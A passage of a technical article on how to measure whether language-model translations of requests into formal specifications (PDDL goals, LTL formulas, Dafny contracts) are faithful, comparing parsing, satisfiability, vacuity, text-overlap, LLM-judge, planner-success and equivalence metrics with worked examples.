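# Measuring the semantic correctness of machine-translated formal specifications

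## What it means for a translated specification to be correct

A formal specification describes, in a language with exact rules of meaning, what a system must do. Engineers use specifications to give goals to planning programs, constrain robot controllers and state what a piece of software must guarantee. Writing them takes training, so researchers have begun using large language models to do it. A person types a request in ordinary language, the model translates it into a specification, and a separate program, such as a planner or a verifier, works from the specification alone. The person gets what they asked for only if the translation is correct. It is hard to measure how often that happens, and many reported scores measure something easier.

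### Why translate at all

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Most planners are sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and complete, meaning that they find a plan whenever one exists, but language models guarantee neither. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 with and without a classical planner on 20 block-stacking tasks. GPT-4 produced a correct plan for 30% of the tasks when it worked alone, compared with 90% when it only translated the tasks and the planner did the search.

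Newer models have weakened that argument. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. The tasks were already written in a formal language, though, so the experiment didn't test translation. Classical planners also still have some advantages, since they typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core and some can guarantee a shortest plan. How much a model gains from translating first now depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), translation raised GPT-5.4 to a perfect score on three of four planning test sets, far above its score without translation, while Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% either way. The case for translation is simpler in software, because a verifier can prove that a program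 meets its specification on every possible input.

None of these guarantees covers whether the specification matches the request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved correct, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification omits the condition that the output contain the same items as the input. A verifier cannot supply that condition because the request is not one of its inputs. Amster and colleagues also assembled 182 pairs in which the request and the contract disagree but the contract passes verification. The pairs come from a collection whose makers required contracts to pass, so the figure does not estimate how often real translations go wrong, but it does show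 that verification can miss such errors completely.

A plan can also satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction, as Quartey (2026) observes of robots in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*. A mistake in the translation may not cause a visible failure later, because the planner or verifier follows the incorrect specification exactly.

### Planning problems, temporal formulas and contracts

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, divides a planning problem between two files. The domain file gives the predicates (the kinds of basic fact, such as one block being on another) and the possible actions. The problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. In LLM+P a human expert supplies the domain file and the language model writes only the problem file. Here is a problem file for Blocks World, a standard test domain in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table:

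```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (on-table A) (on-table B) (on-table C)
         (clear A) (clear B) (clear C) (arm-empty))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C))))
```

A state is the set of basic facts true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which add facts to the state and delete others. For instance, stacking A on B requires the hand to be holding A and B to be clear; it adds `(on A B)` and deletes `(clear B)`. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) defines a goal state as any state that contains all the facts in the goal, so facts that the goal leaves out may be true or false.

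Goals of this kind fix only where a plan must end. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to work by Pnueli in 1977, can also constrain what happens on the way. Its formulas describe traces. A trace is a sequence of states, each listing the basic statements true at that moment. To "and", "or", "not" and "implies", LTL adds four main operators:

- `G p`: p holds now and at every later moment.
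- `F p`: p holds now or at some later moment.
- `X p`: p holds at the next moment.
- `p U q`: q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment until then.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, uses an elevator as its example. The formula `G(call implies F arrive)` means that whenever someone presses the call button, the car eventually arrives. To test one run of the elevator against the formula, a checker goes through the states in order and looks for an arrival at or after each call.

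A formula's meaning also depends on whether traces end. Classical LTL assumes that they never do, so `G F kitchen` requires the robot to keep coming back to the kitchen. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) therefore recommends such formulas for periodic surveillance. Many planning tasks do end, and for them researchers use a variant of LTL that De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013; *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives a compact definition. On a finite trace, `G F kitchen` holds if the robot is in the kitchen in the last state. Whether the formula correctly translates "patrol the kitchen" can therefore depend on which convention is used.

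A program contract consists of a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the procedure must then guarantee. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, these are written with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. For example, the contract for a procedure that removes the front element of an array `a` and returns the rest as `c` requires `a.Length > 0` and ensures `c[..] == a[1..]`, where `a[1..]` means everything from position 1 onward, counting from 0. Amster and colleagues give an example of a contract that has `a[0..a.Length - 1]` instead of `a[1..]`. It has the right form but describes removing the last element. Preconditions can also be wrong. Another of their contracts, for swapping two integers, applies only when the first integer is zero, so it guarantees nothing for nearly all the inputs that the request covers.

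### Two running examples

The tower example starts from the problem file above, with all three blocks on the table. The request is "put A on B and B on C". Consider three candidate goals:

- The full goal: `(on A B) (on B C) (on-table C) (clear A) (arm-empty)`
- The short goal: `(on A B) (on B C)`
- The partial goal: `(on A B)`

The full goal and the short goal are written differently but mean the same thing. If A is on B, B is on C, and there are no other blocks, then C must be on the table, nothing can be on A, and the hand must be empty. The same single reachable state therefore satisfies both goals. This equivalence depends on the list of objects. With a fourth block D, the short goal would also allow states in which D is on A, under C or in the hand, so the two goals would no longer be equivalent.

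Four states satisfy the partial goal: the tower that the person asked for, a different tower with C on A and A on B, and two states with A on B and C either on the table or in the hand. A planner looking for the shortest plan picks up A, puts it on B and stops, leaving B on the table. Every step is legal and the plan reaches the stated goal.

This request is easy to translate because each half of the sentence corresponds to one PDDL fact. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that descriptions in standard benchmarks often match PDDL one-to-one in this way, but that real requests may not; for example, a short sentence can correspond to a very large problem file.

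In the visiting example, the request is "visit a, then b". The ordered formula, `F(a and F b)`, means that at some moment the robot is at a, and at that moment or later it is at b. The unordered formula, `F a and F b`, means that the robot reaches each place at some time. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) lists the two as separate patterns in a catalogue of 22, drawn from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. Menghi and colleagues also warn that the ordered formula does not prevent the robot from visiting b before a. An expert who wants the kitchen visited before the office might well write this formula, but it allows an early trip to the office as long as the robot goes there again after the kitchen. Their remedy adds the condition `(not b) U a`, which forbids b until the robot has reached a. The table compares the three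 formulas on short traces, after which the robot never returns to either place.

| Trace | `F a and F b` | `F(a and F b)` | `F(a and F b) and ((not b) U a)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | holds | holds | holds |
| b, then a | holds | fails | fails |
| b, then a, then b | holds | holds | fails |
| a and b at the same moment | holds | holds | holds |

The last row can occur only if a and b are overlapping areas, not separate rooms. If they overlap, none of the three formulas forces one visit to come after the other. The ordered formula will serve as the reference for the plain request "visit a, then b". A reference is a specification that someone has accepted in advance as a correct translation.

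### Four properties that scores run together

A specification is well-formed if it obeys the grammar of its language. It is satisfiable if some behaviour meets it: a trace that makes the formula true, a plan that reaches the goal, or, for a contract, an acceptable result for every permitted input. It is equivalent to a reference if exactly the same behaviours satisfy both. It is faithful if it means what the request means, and this is the only one of the four properties that the person making the request cares about.

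Even well-formedness depends on which check is used. Liu and colleagues show a problem file in which GPT-4 got the PDDL syntax right but invented a predicate, `empty`, and left out the fact that one block was on the table. A syntax check alone accepts the file, while a check against the domain file catches the invented predicate but not the missing fact.

A well-formed specification can be impossible to satisfy. The goal `(and (on A B) (on B A))` parses, but no sequence of moves leads to it. The formula `G(not a) and F a` also parses, but no trace makes it true. A satisfiable specification can still differ from the reference. The partial goal has a plan and many traces satisfy the unordered formula, but both allow behaviour that the reference rules out.

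A generated specification can be equivalent to its reference without being faithful, because the reference itself may be wrong. If a benchmark's reference for "sort this list" requires only increasing order, a generated contract that requires the same is equivalent to it and has the same defect. A formula can also match its reference symbol for symbol while the symbols refer to the wrong things. Quartey notes that a generated specification may pass logical checks and still refer to the wrong object. For a robot, faithfulness therefore includes grounding, which means matching basic statements such as `a` to the right places and conditions in the world.

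The four properties do not form a strict hierarchy, however. If someone asks for A on B and B on A, a faithful translation is unsatisfiable. A specification may also be faithful to one reading of a request while the reference encodes another, since "visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not imply an order. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a match with the benchmark's file as evidence that the model has reconstructed that file, but does not treat a failed match as proof that the generated problem is wrong.

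### False acceptance, false rejection and the reported score

A false acceptance occurs when a metric passes an unfaithful specification, and a false rejection occurs when it fails a faithful one. Planner success, which checks whether a planner finds a valid plan for the generated problem, falsely accepts the partial goal in the tower example. A word-for-word comparison with the full goal falsely rejects the short goal.

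These two kinds of error determine how far a reported score lies from the truth. Let c be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, in the sense of faithful. Let s be the share of correct outputs that pass the metric, and f the share of wrong outputs that pass. Correct outputs that pass make up sc of the total. Wrong outputs make up 1 − c of the total, and those that pass make up f(1 − c). The reported score is the sum:

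score = sc + f(1 − c)

Subtracting c gives the error in the score:

score − c = f(1 − c) − (1 − s)c

On the right stand the false acceptances minus the false rejections, each as a share of all outputs. The score exceeds the true accuracy whenever the false acceptances are more numerous, which happens when

c < f / (f + 1 − s)

Epidemiologists use the same relation to correct disease rates from imperfect screening tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in that setting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, which are language models that grade the outputs of other models. In the paper's example, the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, so f = 0.3, s = 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Suppose a translator gets 100 of 200 requests right. The judge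 passes 90 of the correct translations and 30 of the wrong ones, so the reported score is 60%, which overestimates the true accuracy of 50%. If a better translator gets 180 right, the judge passes 162 correct translations and 6 wrong ones, so the reported score is 84%, which underestimates the true accuracy of 90%.

If a metric tests only for something that every correct output must have, then s = 1, and the score overstates accuracy whenever a wrong output passes. If no wrong output passes, then f = 0, and the score is sc, which never exceeds accuracy. Planner success comes close to the s = 1 case, leaving aside impossible requests. Zuo and colleagues found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's planning problems were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. They counted a problem as correct only if it was also solvable, so s = 1 and the formula gives f ≈ 0.93. With values like these, the score barely separates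 good translators from bad ones. Between two models with the same s and f, the difference in score is s − f times the difference in accuracy, so a ten-point gain in correctness would raise the planner-success rate by only about 0.7 points.

Scores can also understate how many translations are faithful. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts of an LLM judge by hand. It had accepted 9 faithful and 3 unfaithful problems, and rejected 8 faithful and 4 unfaithful ones. The judge's score was therefore 12/24 (50%), while 17/24 (71%) of the problems were faithful. The sample is small, and they picked it to cover different kinds of problem, so it gives only a rough idea of the judge's error rates. Still, the judge accepted faithful problems only slightly more often than unfaithful ones in this sample (s was about 0.53 and f about 0.43).

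Given s and f, the true accuracy is c = (score − f)/(s − f), unless s equals f, in which case the score gives no information about c. Estimating s and f requires human labels. Lee and colleagues calculated that, in one setting with the error rates of their example, about 200 labelled cases were needed to locate c within an interval ten percentage points wide. Values measured on one model may not hold for another, because f depends on which mistakes a model makes. A parser catches every missing bracket but no missing goals, so its f is low for a model that makes syntax errors and close to 1 for a model that writes valid PDDL but omits conditions.

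Researchers use five families of metric as stand-ins for faithfulness. Syntactic validity means that a parser accepts the specification. Planner success means that a planner finds a valid plan for the generated problem. Scenario tests check the specification against particular traces, or inputs and outputs, for which the right verdict is known. Back-translation turns the specification back into ordinary language so that a person or a model can compare it with the request. Formal equivalence checking determines algorithmically whether the specification and a reference admit exactly the same behaviours.

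## Parsing, satisfiability and textual match

The metrics that take the least compute do not use the request. Some use only the generated specification, while others compare its text with a reference. A program can apply them to thousands of outputs quickly, which makes them easy to report.

### Parsing and vocabulary

A parser checks only grammar, so it accepts `F(b and F a)`, which reverses the two visits. It can also reject a good translation, for instance when a model writes `[]` where the parser expects `G`, or puts a sentence of explanation before a correct formula.

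Constrained decoding forces a model to write grammatical formulas by blocking, at each step, every token (a word or piece of a word) that could not continue one. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LTLGuard* with small open models on 70 requirements. When Qwen2.5-14B worked unaided, 95.7% of its formulas were valid and 68.5% were correct, meaning equivalent to the expected ones. Putting the grammar in the prompt cut those figures to 57.1% and 34.2%. Adding constrained decoding then raised validity to 97.1%, but correctness only to 50.0%. Another setup kept constrained decoding, dropped the grammar from the prompt, and added parser feedback and worked examples similar to each requirement. Its validity was also 97.1%, even though its correctness was much higher, at 78.6%.

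A vocabulary check compares each name in the specification with a list of permitted names. In PDDL, it also checks the number and types of a predicate's arguments. In the tower example, it rejects `(on A)`, which has too few arguments, and `(on A D)`, because there is no block D. It accepts `(and (on B A) (on C B))`, which specifies the tower upside down.

Some researchers also measure atom recall, the share of the reference's basic statements that appear in the output. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports it for 112 aerospace requirements, alongside two experts' verdicts. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's formulas contained 98.5% of the expected statements, but the experts accepted only 43.8% of the formulas. Across the five methods tested with GPT-4o, recall stayed between 98.1% and 99.5% while correctness ranged from 43.8% to 88.4%, so nearly all the difficulty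 lay in combining the statements correctly.

In other cases, the translator gets the names wrong. *GinSign* (2025) compares each formula with its reference twice, first with placeholders for the basic statements and then with the real ones. On warehouse tasks, an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the structure right every time, but only 38.8% of its formulas were correct with the real statements. A vocabulary check would catch errors that involve an undefined name, but it would miss a formula that names the wrong shelf.

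### Satisfiability and non-triviality

A satisfiability check uses a solver to find out whether any behaviour meets the specification. For LTL, the solver can build an automaton, a graph whose accepting paths correspond to the traces that make the formula true, and search it for an accepting path. For a planning problem, a planner searches for a plan that reaches the goal. LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, so all known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case, but a formula translated from one sentence is usually short enough to check quickly.

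Requirements can contradict each other even when each is satisfiable alone. Andresel and colleagues tested three that do: "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The solver correctly reported that the translated set was unsatisfiable. When the second requirement read "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as `G(not request)`, which means that no request is ever made. The solver again reported a conflict, this time because the mistranslation contradicted the third requirement. An engineer would have to check which formulas conflicted to tell the faithful translation from the unfaithful one.

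With a third wording, "requests are never granted", the model translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula is true of every trace. If anyone makes a request, the third requirement holds, and if nobody does, the first holds because there are no requests to grant. The formula is satisfiable, so the error passes a satisfiability check. A non-triviality check would catch it, because that check also rejects formulas that are true of every trace. A solver detects these by testing whether the formula's negation is satisfiable.

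Program contracts can be trivial in two ways. A postcondition of `true` accepts any result. If no input meets the precondition, every program passes verification because the contract never applies.

### Vacuity

A formula holds vacuously when it is true for a reason unrelated to what its author meant. The elevator formula `G(call implies F arrive)` is true of an elevator whose call button is disconnected, because no call ever registers and so the car never has to arrive.

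The problem first came up in model checking, where a program tests whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant (1994), who described formulas of the form "always, if p then q" in systems where p can never be true. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues (2001) gave an efficient way to detect temporal formulas that hold for the wrong reason, and vacuity checks have since become standard in commercial model checkers.

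Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) generalised the idea by checking whether every part of a formula affects its truth in the system. In the simplest version, the checker replaces one part with `true` or `false`, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and tests the system again. Replacing `F arrive` with `false` gives `G(call implies false)`, which means nobody ever calls. The broken elevator satisfies that too, so the clause about arriving did not affect the original result. The method also produces "interesting witnesses", runs in which the formula holds non-vacuously. For the elevator, that would be a run in which someone calls and the car comes.

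*AutoTrans* (2026), a system that adapts hardware assertions to new processors, accepts an assertion only if a verifier proves it for the processor design and finds it non-vacuous. The paper concludes that no wrong assertion can be accepted, which follows only if "wrong" means false of the design. An assertion weaker than the original can also pass both checks.

Often a translator's output has to be graded before any system exists. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, define a version of the check that needs only the formula. The checker picks a subformula, replaces it throughout with a new basic statement x, and asks a solver for a trace that satisfies the original formula but not the altered one. If no such trace exists, the subformula contributes nothing and the formula is inherently vacuous. Their example is

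`G(busy implies F grant) and G((not busy) implies F grant)`

This formula passes the non-triviality check because some traces satisfy it and others violate it. But it requires a later grant at every moment, whether or not `busy` holds, so it is equivalent to `G F grant` and `busy` is redundant. Such redundancy often indicates a mistake, and checking for it takes at most polynomial space, the same bound as for satisfiability.

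Unlike the non-triviality check, this one can easily reject a faithful translation. If the request was "grants must keep coming, whether or not the server is busy", the formula above is redundant but correct. A similar redundancy test would reject the full goal in the tower example, because deleting `(on-table C)` from it changes nothing.

The table lists faulty translations of "visit a, then b", each with the first check that fails it.

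| Output | Fault | First check to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| `F(a and F b` | missing bracket | parsing |
| `F(a and F c)` | c is undefined | vocabulary |
| `G(not a) and F(a and F b)` | contradicts itself | satisfiability |
| `F a or G(not a)` | true of every trace | non-triviality |
| `F b or F(a and F b)` | means only "visit b" | inherent vacuity |
| `F a and F b` | allows either order | none |
| `F(b and F a)` | reverses the order | none |

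### How many errors get through

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) measured the gap between passing these checks and being correct. Their translator is built on Flan-T5-XL, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. It reads a requirement and a definition of each basic statement, then writes stylised English such as "always, if p, then eventually q". A fixed program converts this into LTL. Spot, a temporal-logic library, then tests the formula for satisfiability and non-triviality, and a repair module tries to fix outputs that fail. Quansah and Bonnah also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that parsed and passed both tests and penalising those that needed repair. The reward did not depend on whether the formula matched the requirement.

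Quansah and Bonnah tested the system on a tenth of a collection of 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Of its outputs, 93.7% were well-formed and 86.2% were also satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were semantically equivalent to the reference. So about two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were wrong. If every equivalent formula passed, about 81% of the wrong ones did too (f ≈ 0.81). Quansah and Bonnah's own breakdown of the errors gives a lower figure, 71.6%, which doesn't fit their pass rates, but by either figure most of the wrong formulas passed.

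In 41 of 100 missed errors examined by hand, the model had put an operator in the wrong place, for example writing `(p U q) implies r` instead of `p U (q implies r)`. In another 28 it had confused similar temporal operators, and 17 had a wrong, missing or invented basic statement.

One of their ablations shows that the checks track meaning only loosely. Removing the definitions of the basic statements barely changed well-formedness, which went from 93.7% to 92.8%, but equivalence dropped to 19.3%. The checks were still useful in training. In another ablation, removing the reward based on them lowered equivalence to 18.2%, even though the reward did not measure meaning.

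The baselines were three general-purpose models and four specialised translators. Each general model saw five worked examples in the results below.

| System | Well-formed | Equivalent to reference |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.6% | 12.9% |
| Seq2Seq-Attn, trained on the same collection | 82.4% | 11.2% |
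| NL2TL | 58.7% | 6.8% |
| Lang2LTL | 41.2% | 2.1% |
| CopyNet-LTL | 38.9% | 1.4% |

The general models all date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how well a current model would do. NL2TL, Lang2LTL and CopyNet-LTL were also at a disadvantage because their developers built them for simpler commands, mostly to robots. Still, the ranking depends on the metric. Seq2Seq-Attn beats all three general models on well-formedness but loses to all three on equivalence.

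### Comparing the text with a reference

If a reference is available, the simplest comparison is exact match, which accepts an output only if its text is identical to the reference. Most versions first remove superficial differences. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), for example, ignores spacing, letter case and the choice of symbol for each operator. If the reference is correct, exact match accepts almost no wrong specifications (f is close to 0), but it rejects many correct ones, such as the short goal in the tower example. The name can also mislead, because *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* uses "exact match" for its experts' verdicts and "binary accuracy" for identical text.

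Overlap scores give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the proportion of the output's sequences of one, two, three and four words that also occur in the reference, separately for each length. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference.

Other metrics compare syntax trees, in which each operator is a node with its arguments below it. *ASSESS* (2025) defines tree edit distance as the minimum cost of turning one tree into another by deleting, inserting and relabelling nodes. If each operation costs 1, d is the distance and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the trees, then

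similarity = 1 − d / max(n₁, n₂)

The reference formula for "visit a, then b", `F(a and F b)`, has five nodes: two `F`s, one `and`, `a` and `b`. The table shows scores for three outputs compared with this reference. For BLEU, each bracket, operator and letter counts as a word.

| Output | Equivalent to reference | Exact match | BLEU | Tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `F(F b and a)` | yes | fail | 0 | 0.6 |
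| `F a and F b` | no | fail | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| `G(a and F b)` | no | fail | 0.81 | 0.8 |

The first output only swaps the two sides of "and", which doesn't change its meaning. It gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Adding one to the counts, a common adjustment for short texts, raises the score to about 0.35, which is still the lowest. The third output differs from the reference by a single symbol and gets the highest scores, but it requires the robot to always be at *a*. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct formula also accepts both wrong ones.

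Counting symbols is no better. LogicSim, a metric in the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), combines differences in the numbers of predicates and operators with the overlap between the two sets of predicates. Such counts cannot distinguish `F a and F b` from the reference, since both contain two `F`s, one `and`, one `a` and one `b`. The survey calls the results of such text-based metrics inadequate.

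Measurements on real outputs agree with the toy example. In *FVEval*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models write assertions about hardware designs, then used a commercial verification tool to test whether each was equivalent to an engineer's version. BLEU was almost uncorrelated with equivalence, with coefficients of 0.056 and 0.093. On 79 assertions written by experts, Llama-3.1-8b had the highest BLEU score but was right only 20.3% of the time, while GPT-4o scored slightly lower on BLEU and was right 45.6%.

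BLEU and semantic equivalence can move in opposite directions. In *FVRuleLearner* (2026), giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 three worked examples raised its BLEU score on one set of hardware assertions from 0.62 to 0.68 and its share of well-formed outputs from 91.7% to 95.0%, but equivalence fell from 53.3% to 46.7%. The fall in equivalence amounts to only four assertions out of 60, and on a larger set both BLEU and equivalence rose slightly. A plausible explanation is that the examples taught the model the style of the references, which raises BLEU whether or not the logic is right.

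Better tree metrics can remove some of the false rejections. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) accounts for rewrites that preserve meaning, such as renaming a variable throughout a formula. If swapping the sides of "and" also didn't count as an edit, `F(F b and a)` would get a perfect score. But someone has to list the rewrites in advance, and the output with `G` in place of `F` would still score 0.8. A list complete enough to connect every pair of equivalent formulas would effectively be an equivalence checker.

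### Exact match with a judge for the remainder

A common compromise is to accept exact matches automatically and send everything else to an LLM judge. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) did this for UPPAAL, a tool for verifying models of timed systems. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate requirements from three scenarios into 72 queries for the probability that a condition, such as a robot having delivered a coffee, becomes true within a given time. The same model acted as judge.

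UPPAAL's compiler accepted 69 of the queries (95.8%), and 25 (34.7%) matched the reference exactly. The judge accepted 31 of the other 44 that compiled, bringing the total to 56 (77.8%). Some differences were harmless, such as measuring the distance from human to robot instead of from robot to human. Others were harder to compare. A query might check the robot's coordinates where the reference checks whether the navigation action has finished, and the two agree only if the system model links them correctly.

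Exact match clearly understates accuracy here, but the estimate of how much depends on the judge, and any errors it made affect the 77.8% figure. If the exact matches are correct, the true figure could in principle lie anywhere from 34.7%, if every query the judge accepted was wrong, to 95.8%, if every query it rejected was right. Each mistaken verdict shifts the score by 1.4 points unless another cancels it out. Tagliaferro and colleagues also told the judge to tolerate small differences in time limits, although a query with a different limit is not strictly equivalent. In the factory scenario, the judge accepted all 25 queries it assessed, compared with 3 of 7 and 3 of 12 in the other two. The factory queries may simply have been better, since many of them used the alternative formulation based on completed actions. But if the judge was wrong to treat that formulation as equivalent, it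 probably repeated the mistake many times, and 25 of its 31 acceptances came from that scenario.

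## Planner success compared with equivalence of planning problems

Researchers often evaluate generated planning problems by whether a planner can solve them, because this requires no reference, unlike comparing text. Equivalence checking also requires a reference, but it tests whether the file describes the right problem and not just a solvable one. Zuo and colleagues applied both metrics to the same outputs in their Planetarium benchmark and got very different results.

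### What a validated plan proves

A planner such as Fast Downward reads the domain file and the generated problem file and searches for a plan. A validator, usually VAL, then replays the plan from the initial state. It checks that each action's preconditions hold, applies the effects, and checks at the end that every goal fact is true. A plan that passes proves that the generated problem has a solution, but not that the problem matches the request, because neither program reads the request.

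Some mistakes can never make this test fail. If a model leaves facts out of the goal, every state that satisfies the full goal also satisfies the shorter one, so any plan for the requested problem also solves the generated one. Extra facts in the initial state have the same effect, provided that no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false. Every action in the original plan remains possible, and the plan ends in a state containing at least the same facts. In the extreme case, a model copies the finished tower into the initial state, and a plan with no actions passes.

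A planner can therefore detect only errors that make a problem harder. If the model leaves `(arm-empty)` out of the initial state, the hand can never pick anything up and the planner finds no plan. It also finds none if the goal contradicts itself.

In the tower example, the robot can reach 22 states: 13 with an empty hand and 9 with a block in it. The table shows the results for five possible goals.

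| Generated goal | Reachable states that satisfy it | Shortest plan | Planner success |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(on A B) (on B C)` | 1 | 4 actions | pass |
| `(on A B)` | 4 | 2 actions | pass |
| no facts at all | 22 | 0 actions | pass |
| `(on B A) (on C B)` | 1 | 4 actions | pass |
| `(on A B) (on B A)` | 0 | none | fail |

When facts are dropped from a goal, more states satisfy it, and the planner usually reaches one sooner. Weaker goals can therefore raise the success rate even when all the requested problems have solutions, because the planner is less likely to run out of time.

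The upside-down tower in the fourth row is no weaker as a goal than the requested one. It passes because a robot in Blocks World can get from any arrangement to any other by taking everything apart and starting again. If the initial state is right, planner success in this domain tests only whether the goal is physically possible. The same test would catch more mistakes in a domain with dead ends, such as one where a truck can run out of fuel.

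*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) lists weakened goals, omitted constraints, altered object types and distorted actions as errors that can leave a problem solvable. Distorted actions are a risk only when the model also writes the domain file.

False rejections are rarer. Apart from impossible requests, they occur mainly when a planner runs out of time on a faithful problem. Some Planetarium problems are too large for general-purpose planners to solve quickly and reliably, so Zuo and colleagues wrote special planners for two of their three domains.

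### When two planning problems are equivalent

Zuo and colleagues describe a planning problem as a tuple (L, S, A, γ, sᵢ, g). L is the set of all basic facts, formed by applying every predicate to every combination of objects. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and γ is the function that gives the result of taking an action in a state. The initial state is sᵢ, and g is the set of goal facts, so the goal states are S_g = {s ∈ S : g ⊆ s}.

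Two problems with the same actions and the same γ are equivalent if some one-to-one correspondence between their facts turns

- the states of the first problem into the states of the second,
- the initial state of the first into the initial state of the second, and
- the goal states of the first into the goal states of the second.

The third condition compares goal states and not goal facts, which is why the short and full goals for the tower can count as equivalent. The correspondence also allows for different names, so a model may write `block1` where the reference has `A`. Both problems use the same domain file and so the same predicates, which means that finding a correspondence comes down to pairing up the objects. (Comparing two domain files is a separate and harder problem.)

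For this definition to work, S must contain only states that the robot can reach. If S included impossible combinations, it would contain a state in which A is on B, B is on C and B is clear. That state could satisfy the short goal but not the full goal, so the two goals would no longer be equivalent.

Listing all the goal states is impractical for larger problems, since even ten blocks have about 105 million reachable states. Planetarium instead completes each goal by adding every fact that is true in all of its reachable goal states. The completed goal, g\*, has the same reachable goal states as the original, since those states already contain the added facts. So if two goals have the same completed form, they have the same reachable goal states. The converse also holds, because g\* consists of the facts those states have in common.

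This argument requires each goal to be a list of facts that must all be true. STRIPS, the basic subset of PDDL that Planetarium uses, allows only such goals. The method would fail for a goal such as "A on B or B on A", because no single fact is true in every state that satisfies it. Its completed form would be empty, the same as for a goal with no facts, although the two goals are different.

### Running the algorithm on the tower

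Suppose the reference has the full goal and a model has written the short one. The program first turns each file into two graphs, which Zuo and colleagues call scene graphs, one for the initial state and one for the goal. Each object gets a node, and each fact gets a node labelled with its predicate. Edges connect each fact to its arguments, and each edge's label gives the predicate, the position of the argument and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal. Without the positions, `(on A B)` and `(on B A)` would look the same.

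The graph of the initial state has three object nodes, seven fact nodes and six edges (`arm-empty` has no arguments, so its node has no edges). The short goal has two fact nodes and four edges, while the full goal has five fact nodes and six edges.

The program next runs three quick checks. If the files have different numbers of objects or their initial graphs don't match, the problems are not equivalent. If the initial and goal graphs taken together already match, the problems are equivalent. Here the object counts and initial graphs match, but the goals have different numbers of facts, so the program has to continue.

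The algorithm should also continue when two goals have the same number of facts but don't match. For example, `(on A B) (on B C) (clear A)` and `(on A B) (on B C) (on-table C)` both describe the requested tower. In one proof of the algorithm's correctness, Zuo and colleagues assume that equivalent goals of equal length already match at this stage, but this pair is a counterexample.

The program completes the goals by applying rules about how blocks behave. The short goal leaves open what is above A and what is below C. C cannot be on A, because A rests on B and B rests on C. A must therefore be the top of the tower and C the bottom, so the program adds `(clear A)` and `(on-table C)`. The hand could be holding a block only if the goal left open both what is above that block and what is below it. No block meets this condition, so the program also adds `(arm-empty)`. The short goal now has the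 same five facts as the full goal.

Last, the program joins each initial graph to its completed goal graph and looks for an isomorphism between the combined graphs. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of nodes that preserves all edges and labels. Matching each block to the block with the same name gives an isomorphism, so the program accepts the short goal.

Completion adds no facts to the partial goal, `(on A B)`. The table lists the four states that satisfy this goal and the three other facts that come closest to holding in all of them.

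| State | `(on A B)` | `(on-table B)` | `(clear A)` | `(arm-empty)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on B, B on C | true | false | true | true |
| C on A, A on B | true | true | false | true |
| A on B, C on the table | true | true | true | true |
| A on B, C in the hand | true | true | true | false |

Only `(on A B)` holds in all four states. A goal with one fact cannot match a reference with five, so the program rejects the partial goal, even though it passed the planner success test.

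### Goals with and without object identity

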